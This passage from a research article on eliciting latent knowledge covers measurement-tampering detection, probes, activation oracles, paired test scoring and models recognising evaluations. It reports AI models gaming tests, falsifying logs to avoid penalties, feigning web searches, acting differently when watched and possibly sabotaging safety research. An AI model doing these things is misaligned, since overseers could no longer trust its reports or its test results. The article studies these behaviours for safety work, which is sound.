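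With this approach, only one reporter has to notice a theft. If a reporter raises an alarm where people see nothing wrong, it is probably not just imitating them, so a disagreement is informative. This argument fails if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

Simulated cases also have a practical weakness. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build simulations varied and realistic enough to train a competitive predictor. Developers could add real recordings, but a reporter that translates honestly in simulation might not do so on the recordings. A learned simulator might be more realistic, but developers would have to find out what is true inside it.

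The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes finding the normal reason that the diamond appears on camera, and checking whether the same reason explains its appearance in a new case. A developer could identify the normal reason from ordinary cases and save the constructed thefts for testing.

### What experiments can test

Experiments can test several of the premises on a smaller scale, though they can't show that every future predictor will keep a usable concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues suggest training reporters on weaker data and evaluating them with overseers who weren't involved in the training. A builder could do this by keeping one trick secret from the people who make the training cases.

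| Premise | Experiment | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training on tricks people understand leads to honest answers about tricks they don't | Keep one mechanism secret from the people making the training cases, then test the reporter on thefts that use it | Whether a much more capable AI's tricks would give the same result |
| Looking up an answer is cheaper than working it out | Limit the reporter's computation and increase the number of box swaps | Whether training could find a cheaper dishonest shortcut |
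| The reporter doesn't depend on signs of doctoring | Make sham edits to inputs and see whether its answers change | Whether it uses signs that the sham edits don't reproduce |
| A change to the predictor's state works like a change to the world | Remove the diamond in the predictor's state and compare its later predictions with a twin rollout in which the simulator removed the diamond | Whether a reporter trained with such changes would learn to read a hidden signal |

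## What training experiments on constructed cases have found

Researchers have trained reporters on constructed inputs and tested them on cases that differ from the training data. In an early example, Roger and colleagues created four datasets, including the vault made of Python programs, and tested whether a reporter can learn to recognize complete tampering without seeing a labeled example of it.

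### A vault program, step by step

The table follows the program described earlier, which removes the diamond while keeping all three measurements positive. Shine and hardness are positive when they equal 5, the value for a real diamond, and the description is positive when it mentions a diamond.

| Step | Objects in the vault | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | 5 | 5 | Mentions a diamond |
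| The protector makes the shine function always return 5 | Diamond | 5 | 5 | Mentions a diamond |
| The protector puts a hard rock in front of the diamond | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Mentions a diamond |
| The protector replaces the description with a fixed text | Rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | Mentions a diamond |
| The robber takes the last object | Rock | 5 (fixed) | 5 (from the rock) | Mentions a diamond (fixed) |

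Roger and colleagues call a case a fake positive when the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. In a real positive, the diamond is still there. The model reads a program without its output and learns to predict the measurements.

The researchers wrote 105 templates for actions such as removing an object, adding a decoy or replacing Python's print function. The 29 easy templates never produce a fake positive, but the 76 hard ones can. Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions.

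The trusted set has 5,000 programs made only from easy templates, so the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs that also use hard templates. Of these, 40 percent are real positives, 10 percent are fake positives, 35 percent have three negative measurements, and 15 percent have mixed measurements. The researchers raised the share of fake positives to 40 percent in the test set to measure performance on them more precisely.

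The test set leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. A reporter that only detects tampering could therefore score as well as one that detects diamonds. The researchers accept this because either could remove an AI's incentive to tamper, but a good score does not show that a reporter answers the question about the diamond.

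### The other three datasets

| Dataset | Latent fact | Measurements | Source of the true label | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Will the AI's profit be in the bank? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in transaction records | GPT-4's judgment | Stories in very simple English, from a smaller set of prompts |
| Text properties | Does a passage meet a certain condition? | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a movie reference | GPT-4's judgment | Passages with rules that don't imitate the measured properties |
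| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Reference solutions, some written by GPT-4 | Functions of at most four lines |

The text dataset is the most complicated. Each input lists rules for editing a passage, and the last rule adds all three measured properties if its condition holds. Other rules can add similar properties, so all three measurements may be positive even if the last rule's condition doesn't hold.

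Fake positives make up 13 percent of the training stories, 2 percent of the training passages and 5 percent of the untrusted functions. Only the vault programs are labeled entirely by running them. Reported success on the stories and passages partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

### Learning without a labeled example of full tampering

During training, the untrusted examples have measurements but no true labels, so real and fake positives have identical measurement labels. No training example is labeled as complete tampering, which makes this task harder than training on the labeled divergent cases described earlier.

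The probe methods start with a language model already trained to predict measurements on both sets. Let h(x) be its activations for input x at the position where it predicts whether all measurements will be positive. A linear probe turns these into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Let T be the trusted set and U the untrusted set. U⁺ contains the untrusted inputs whose measurements are all positive, and U⁻ contains the rest. Let a(x) be 1 if all of x's measurements are positive and 0 otherwise, and let L be a loss that is small when a predicted probability is close to its label.

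The simplest probe uses only trusted data and minimizes the average of L(p(x), a(x)) over T. Like the labels on easy cases discussed earlier, trusted data can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that goes by appearances.

Another probe learns from inconsistent measurements. If the protector fixes the shine function but forgets the rock and the description, the program prints one positive and two negative measurements after the theft. Let z(x) be 1 if the measurements agree and 0 if they don't. The probe minimizes the average of L(p(x), z(x)) over T and the inconsistent part of U. It should give consistent, untampered inputs a high score. If successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model, fake positives should get a low score.

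A third method removes the direction in the activations associated with positive measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted set. It uses these formulas:

d = average of h(x) over U⁺ − average of h(x) over U⁻

n = d / ‖d‖

h′(x) = h(x) − (h(x) · n)n

To see why this could help, imagine activations with only two numbers. The first is 1 if all measurements are positive, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. Real positives are at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, 0) and ordinary thefts at (0, 0). If four-fifths of the untrusted positives are real, d is (1, 0.8). Removing this direction leaves the activations on a line, with real positives at 0.16, thefts at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. A probe that learns to put real positives above thefts on the trusted set will put fake positives below both.

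In this example, real positives move closer to thefts as fake positives become rarer. This fits the vault experiments, where the method worked best when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

Exclusion fine-tuning changes the model itself. Let p₀ be its prediction that all measurements are positive, and pᵢ its prediction for measurement mᵢ. Training minimizes the sum of two averages:

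- Over T and U⁻: L(p₀(x), a(x)) + Σᵢ L(pᵢ(x), mᵢ)
- Over U⁺: Σᵢ L(pᵢ(x), mᵢ)

The overall prediction gets no training on untrusted positives. The researchers hoped that it would then depend on the diamond and stop using evidence that each measurement had been faked. This would not work if the model first predicted the individual measurements and then combined them.

They also tried a "dirtiness" probe that separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.

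### What worked on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC at separating real positives from fake ones. On the vault programs, with a 350-million-parameter model, the probe for inconsistent measurements scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three methods and the probe trained after removing the measurement direction all beat the simple baselines of fine-tuning a model on trusted data alone or on all the measurements.

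The measurement predictor's own AUROC gives a sense of whether each dataset is suitable for the test.

| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Separating real from fake positives | Compared with a probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 0.93–0.97 | Four methods beat the baselines | The paper's accounts differ |
| Stories | 0.91–0.92 | The probe for inconsistent measurements did best | True-label probe nearly perfect, others well behind |
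| Text properties | 0.75–0.84 | The same probe beat the baselines | Clear gap |
| Function correctness | 0.77–0.80 | No method clearly beat the baselines | Large gap |

For the vault, the paper describes four methods as close to the probe trained on true labels in its summary, but as not close in its results section. The methods' scores show that they separated most real positives from fake ones.

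The probe trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones. A rule that fits all the trusted examples can therefore be worse than guessing at telling real positives from fake ones. On functions, the predictor was weak, so any method was likely to fail.

The vault methods performed about as well on programs made with hard templates left out of the dataset as on programs made with familiar ones. The experiment used eight versions of the dataset, each missing a quarter of the hard templates. But the same researchers made the templates and often used similar tricks, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a kind of tampering unknown to the builders.

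Performance also stayed similar when the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with arbitrary letters. They took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns that did not depend on knowing Python's syntax. These patterns might include artifacts left by the templates.

In a variation on the stories, the researchers also stated whether the auditor's measurements would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. The probe for inconsistent measurements then failed, perhaps because it had learned whether an overseer would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred. Training a whole model from scratch on the same distinction worked better, and some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95.

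The explanation for exclusion fine-tuning is also doubtful. On the vault programs, simply leaving out untrusted positives scored 0.90, about the same as the full method, so training on their individual measurements did not seem to add anything.

Roger and colleagues consider the vault their least realistic dataset. The functions dataset is closest to ordinary machine learning problems, but showing the test cases to the model is unrealistic. The functions and passages datasets lack cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence. Nobody trained an AI to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues expect their methods to fail in some important cases of tampering.

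### Models trained to make mistakes

Researchers can also construct cases with a known truth by training a model to give wrong answers under a known condition. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They knew the correct answers and could tell from the keyword when the model's output should differ from them.

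Linear probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answers even when the models gave wrong ones. The best probing method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between prompts the models answered truthfully and prompts they did not, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

This was early evidence that a probe can extract an answer that differs from a model's output. But a keyword is a simple and consistent trigger, and a model trained to make errors when it appears may represent the correct answer in a form that is unusually easy for a probe to extract.

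### Training on text the model did not write

Natural examples of behaviors such as deception are scarce, so developers often train probes on constructed responses. A developer can ask a model to deceive, or use deceptive text from another model. The instruction provides the intended label.

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) examined this practice for eight kinds of behavior. How the training responses were produced could substantially affect a probe's performance, but the size of the effect depended on the behavior. Changing the subject matter between training and testing usually reduced performance more, especially for deception probes. For those probes, a good score on new examples from the same dataset would be weak evidence of good performance in other settings.

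*Testing few shot coup probes* found that, on models with planted triggers, probes trained with off-policy examples sometimes performed worse than probes trained on a few on-policy examples alone.

Synthetic training data can still work well. A workshop abstract posted under another talk's title, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describes probes trained on synthetic data to detect conversations where significant harm is possible. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. However, the text of the conversation indicates the danger, so this result doesn't show whether a probe can detect a fact that the text conceals.

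### Asking questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, unlike probes, which are usually limited to one fixed question. They used a control prompt to give the studied model some trait, such as talking like a pirate, then recorded its activations and paired them with a question and answer about the trait. The answer comes from the prompt, so the label is known by construction.

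The label records the instruction, not whether the model followed it. Some examples include only activations from the later conversation, so the decoder has to infer the instruction from its effects.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded this approach. They trained their oracles on about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts came from the LatentQA data.
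- 336,000 yes-or-no questions came from seven classification datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 examples asked for the text just before or after the point where the activations came from.

The last kind needs no human labels because the surrounding text is already known. To give an activation vector v to the oracle, the researchers add it to one of the oracle's own activation vectors, h, after matching their sizes:

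h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

All the oracle's training activations came from the original version of each studied model. The main tests used fine-tuned copies, so the oracle had to find something the original model did not contain.

One test used 20 models that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The training determined the correct answer, and the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model received a hidden instruction in encoded form. The oracle recovered it 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method of that kind. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that used only the model's text.

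The oracle could also describe differences between the activations of original and fine-tuned models, although it had never been trained on differences. An auditing agent that used these descriptions could generally identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as an existing method. Higher scores required recognizing that something was wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because most of these models showed little general misalignment.

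### Facts that are not in the text

An oracle can do well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text (text inversion). It would then resemble a human simulator. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test called PersonaQA to rule this out. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, then give it only a person's name.

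Karvonen and colleagues built a version with 100 people and shuffled attributes such as country and favorite food among them, so a name would not suggest the answer. For example, Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice. They then generated 500 biographies and interviews for each person and fine-tuned models on these texts.

When asked directly, the fine-tuned models gave the right attributes more than 80 percent of the time. Oracles for the open-weight models gave the right attributes only about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model, reached 35 percent.

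The fall from 80 to 14 percent does not cleanly measure the oracles' error. The fine-tuned models themselves were right only about 55 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would give 50. So the oracles' input activations may not have contained the facts in a usable form, in which case the test did not meet the knowability condition.

The oracles also generalized to seven classification datasets not used in training. Adding more kinds of training data usually helped, even in an experiment that fixed the number of examples at 400,000. This agrees with the results on edited text, where the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

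However, the oracles often guessed wrong and had not learned to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that their models have narrow, deliberately added behaviors, while ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

### Better questions for the oracle

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that the LatentQA data encourage vague answers and guessing, because many of the questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations. They replaced these questions with ones about what the studied model went on to think.

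A language model splits a piece of the studied model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer it using activations from the first part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but possible to answer from its activations. The answer is based on the real continuation, but a model still writes the question and judges whether it is suitable.

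The evaluation adjusts scores so that guessing gives zero. Replacing the old questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Keeping the old questions but using the studied model's own reasoning for the text prediction task raised it only to 0.274. All the changes together raised it to 0.435. The new questions also used the studied model's own reasoning, so the benefit of using that reasoning is hard to isolate.

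Measured performance also depended on the choice of score. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, an earlier oracle was right only 50 percent of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83. It usually answered "no," but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, so the activations contained a useful signal that its final answers did not reflect.

The oracles still hallucinated often. In a secret-word test, keeping an answer only when the oracle gave it in at least eight of ten tries raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold. Extra training on narrow tasks did not help the oracles beat simple linear probes.

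Independent checks of LatentQA are also incomplete. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its team could not reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model. They left it out of their comparison because a faulty reproduction could be mistaken for a failure of the method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalization as an open problem for LatentQA.

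### Which changes the reporters survived

The trained reporters generalized best to new examples from the same family as their training data. Vault probes worked on unseen templates, and activation oracles worked on new classification questions. Some reporters also generalized to a larger change when the new cases produced evidence similar to what they had trained on. For example, inconsistent measurements helped a probe recognize complete tampering.

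Changing the subject hurt performance more, especially for deception probes, and results were uneven when a fact existed only in a model's weights. The oracles' success on fine-tuned models shows that they can sometimes recover information absent from the text, but a reporter that has to report whether a diamond is safe must be right more often than one time in five or seven. None of these experiments tested tampering that the builders could not understand.

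## Testing a reporter on constructed cases

Training a reporter takes many constructed cases, but a test can use far fewer, so the builder can check each one more carefully. Suppose a developer claims that a reporter is right about swapped diamonds at least 95 percent of the time. A reporter that accurate would get five or more of 20 cases wrong only about once in 400 tests, so five errors would be strong evidence against the claim if the labels are correct and the predictor had the information to answer.

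A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A reporter that gets all 20 cases right could still be wrong about as many as 14 percent of swapped diamonds, at 95 percent confidence. If no case involved a hacked camera, the score is no evidence about hacked cameras. Contrast sets have the same limitation.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before running the test, the builder should write down the claim, the score that would refute it, and the answers each candidate reporter would give. Afterward, the builder can too easily find some group of cases on which the reporter did well.

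In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as before.

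The hypothesis covered all 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts' average score over all 20 was no better, so the researchers reported that the data did not support it. The forecasts were closer, however, for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Leaving out whole methods and whole tricks

A builder can hold back a kind of deception as well as a construction method. For the vault, the split could look like this:

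| | Glass copy | Photograph over the lens | Replayed footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Train | Train | Test only |
| Composited video | Train | Train | Test only |
| Spliced recordings | Test only | Test only | Test only |

If the reporter failed only on spliced recordings, that would be a reason to run more artifact tests, while failing only on replayed footage would suggest that it had learned to recognize particular tricks. The bottom right cell, where both the method and the trick are new, is the closest to a deception nobody prepared for. If the developers change the reporter after seeing these results, they need new test cases, because the old ones have influenced its training.

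Each cell of the table also needs sham edits and ordinary cases. The ordinary cases measure false alarms, which matter because real thefts are rare. If a theft happens on one night in 1,000, a reporter that catches every theft but also reports one on 2 percent of quiet nights will raise about 20 false alarms for each real theft.

### Scoring pairs as well as items

A useful pair consists of two inputs that look the same to the observer but have different correct answers, such as a real diamond and a glass copy. The reporter gets credit for the pair only if it answers correctly on both inputs.

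A reporter that follows appearances gives the same answer to both items in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50 percent on items and zero on pairs. A reporter that guesses independently on each item also scores 50 percent on items, but it gets both right in ½ × ½ = 25 percent of pairs. Only the pair score distinguishes the two reporters.

The four endings of the simulated vault form two kinds of pair, one showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. The table gives the expected scores in percent.

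| Reporter | Items | Pairs showing a diamond | Pairs showing an empty pedestal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, if the predictor knows the answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "no" if it detects a trick, otherwise follows the video | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses independently | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The builder should report the two kinds of pair separately, since the reporter that detects tricks fails only one of them.

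Item accuracy limits the pair score but does not determine it. If a reporter gets 80 percent of items right, its pair score can range from 60 percent, if no pair contains two errors, to 80 percent, if every pair with an error contains two.

The margin of error depends on the number of pairs. With 200 pairs and 80 percent of them correct, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 points. Treating the 400 inputs as independent would be a mistake, because two inputs made from one scene tend to be easy or hard together. Pairs that share a scene are not independent either. If the 200 pairs come from 100 scenes, and both pairs from a scene always succeed or fail together, the margin grows to 7.8 points.

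### Changing the picture in the middle of a conversation

In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used paired scoring to test whether vision-language models revise their answers when a picture changes. They made 2,048 pairs of original and edited images, 512 for each of four kinds of edit. The question was the same for both images in a pair, and the correct answer changed in 1,727 of the pairs.

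Each test was a two-turn conversation. The model answered a question about the original image, then received the edited image and the same question, with its first answer still in view. The researchers counted a strict paired correct flip only if both answers were right. If their software couldn't read an answer, they counted it as wrong.

They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One answered directly. The other two first did some of their reasoning in vectors of numbers instead of words. One of these was trained with an earlier method, LVR-RL, and the other with the researchers' own method, ReaLVR, which trains the vectors to preserve the relevant visual evidence. The table gives strict paired correct flips as a percentage of the pairs whose answer changed.

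| Edit | Pairs | Direct | LVR-RL | ReaLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color changed | 442 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 73.1 |
| Object removed | 417 | 52.3 | 6.7 | 69.8 |
| Shape swapped | 433 | 51.7 | 5.8 | 70.2 |
| Positions swapped | 435 | 49.4 | 5.1 | 68.3 |

LVR-RL answered correctly for 77 to 79 percent of the original images but only 8 to 11 percent of the edited ones, where it usually repeated its first answer.

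The 321 pairs whose correct answer stayed the same work much like sham edits. On these pairs, the direct model wrongly changed its answer 11 to 13 percent of the time, LVR-RL 3 to 8 percent, and ReaLVR 5 to 7 percent. LVR-RL rarely changed its answer at all, so its low rate is not evidence of better performance. The rates are imprecise because each kind of edit has only 70 to 95 pairs.

Ordinary accuracy would not have shown most of the differences among the four variants of Xiao and colleagues' training method. The variants' average scores on five standard benchmarks ranged only from 61.5 to 63.6 percent, while their rates of strict paired correct flips ranged from 22.4 to 59.2 percent.

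The two-turn test does not show why a model fails. The model may not detect the change, or it may detect it but repeat its earlier answer. On MMVP, a benchmark that presents each image in a separate conversation, LVR-RL scored 64.2 percent and ReaLVR 72.0, a much smaller gap. MMVP uses different images, but the smaller gap suggests that the earlier answer matters a great deal. Asking about each edited image in a new conversation would separate the two explanations. Both versions are useful for testing a vault reporter, because it must still detect a theft after repeatedly answering "yes".

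### When a model recognizes the test

These scores apply to real use only if the model would answer the same way there. It may not if it can detect a test. A language model could answer more carefully when it detects one, and a probe could learn to use signs inside the predictor that it has detected one.

According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), *EvalDetectBench* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of this ability. Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best AUROC among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

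A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that unprompted recognition had increased while OpenAI was training its reasoning model o3. In a 2026 follow-up for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during capabilities training, before any safety training. The capabilities training had not included alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

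Suppressing this reasoning made the model misbehave covertly more often, and inserting it had the opposite effect, as *The Evaluation Differential* recounts (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026).

Later measurements show that recognition is common. Li and colleagues tested 12 models and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model from each of three major companies scoring highest in its family. These figures aren't directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts differ. They also depend on the method, since using the same questions for every model lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08. Which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

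Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labeled 99 to 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It labeled 5.1 percent of replies generated from real conversations as tests, so starting from real inputs removed most of the difference.

A model can recognize a test from its surroundings or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two by taking tasks from their own staff's use of a coding assistant and running them again in a simulated environment. When models had to pick which of two transcripts came from an evaluation, the best was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could still recognize scenarios as tests when they offered a chance to sabotage safety research, often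 because the stakes were unusually high.

A theft in a vault is just as unusual, so a capable model might suspect a test from the theft alone, however realistic the video. This is less of a problem if a real theft would make the model equally suspicious, because the test would still resemble real use.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may recognize a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 percent of problems in a software benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Training can also change what a model writes down. In one test, an agent could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, misbehavior on this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to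 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned better motives or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

### Why a pass loses more than a failure

If a reporter gives a false answer when its predictor had the information to correct it, the reporter is not always honest, whether or not it recognized the test. If it passes, it may have done so only because it recognized the test.

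Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a test finds deceptive behavior in 5 percent of runs and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10 percent. If the rate in the test is 20 percentage points lower because the model recognizes the test, the rate in real use is 25 percent and the claim is false. The test still shows that the model can behave deceptively.

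Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse, either because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences or because it guesses wrongly what the test rewards. The failure rate in a test is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use, though a single failure can refute a claim that the reporter never lies.

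Averaging a reporter's scores on test-like and natural inputs would hide the problem. A reporter that is right on every test-like input and wrong on every natural one scores 50 percent on an even mixture, the same as one that is right half the time on each, so the builder has to report the two scores separately.

### Divergent cases that nobody built

People sometimes discover that appearances misled them in a case nobody constructed. For example, an inventory check might reveal that the diamond on the pedestal has been glass since March. The developers could then test the reporter on the March recordings, provided that it had not trained on them.

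Williams and colleagues describe a natural case in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user would think a search had taken place, but a record of the tool calls could show what the model had done. The researchers found that auditing replies generated from earlier conversations would have revealed this behavior before release.

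Natural cases have no construction artifacts and can include tricks that the builder never imagined, but they are scarce. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has less than a 10 percent chance of containing one. Labeled natural cases are also a biased sample, because people can label only the deceptions they eventually discover. A reporter that catches all of these may still miss deceptions that are better hidden.

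### What to disclose

Vishwarupe and colleagues list minimum requirements for reporting a test that a model may recognize, and Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores beside the results. For a reporter, the published account should include:

- the claim, the score that would have refuted it, when the builder fixed both, and any later changes
- the source of the labels, the estimated error rate, and the evidence that the predictor could know the answers
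- the construction methods and kinds of deception in the test, and which of them the reporter had trained on
- the number of scenes, items and pairs, with separate scores and margins of error for each kind of case
- the results on ordinary inputs, sham edits and artifact tests
- how often the model mentioned being tested, how well it recognized the test when asked, and the same measurements on real inputs
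- the model version, prompts, settings and number of runs, along with any cases the builder excluded and why
- the results on natural divergent cases, and how people discovered the truth about them
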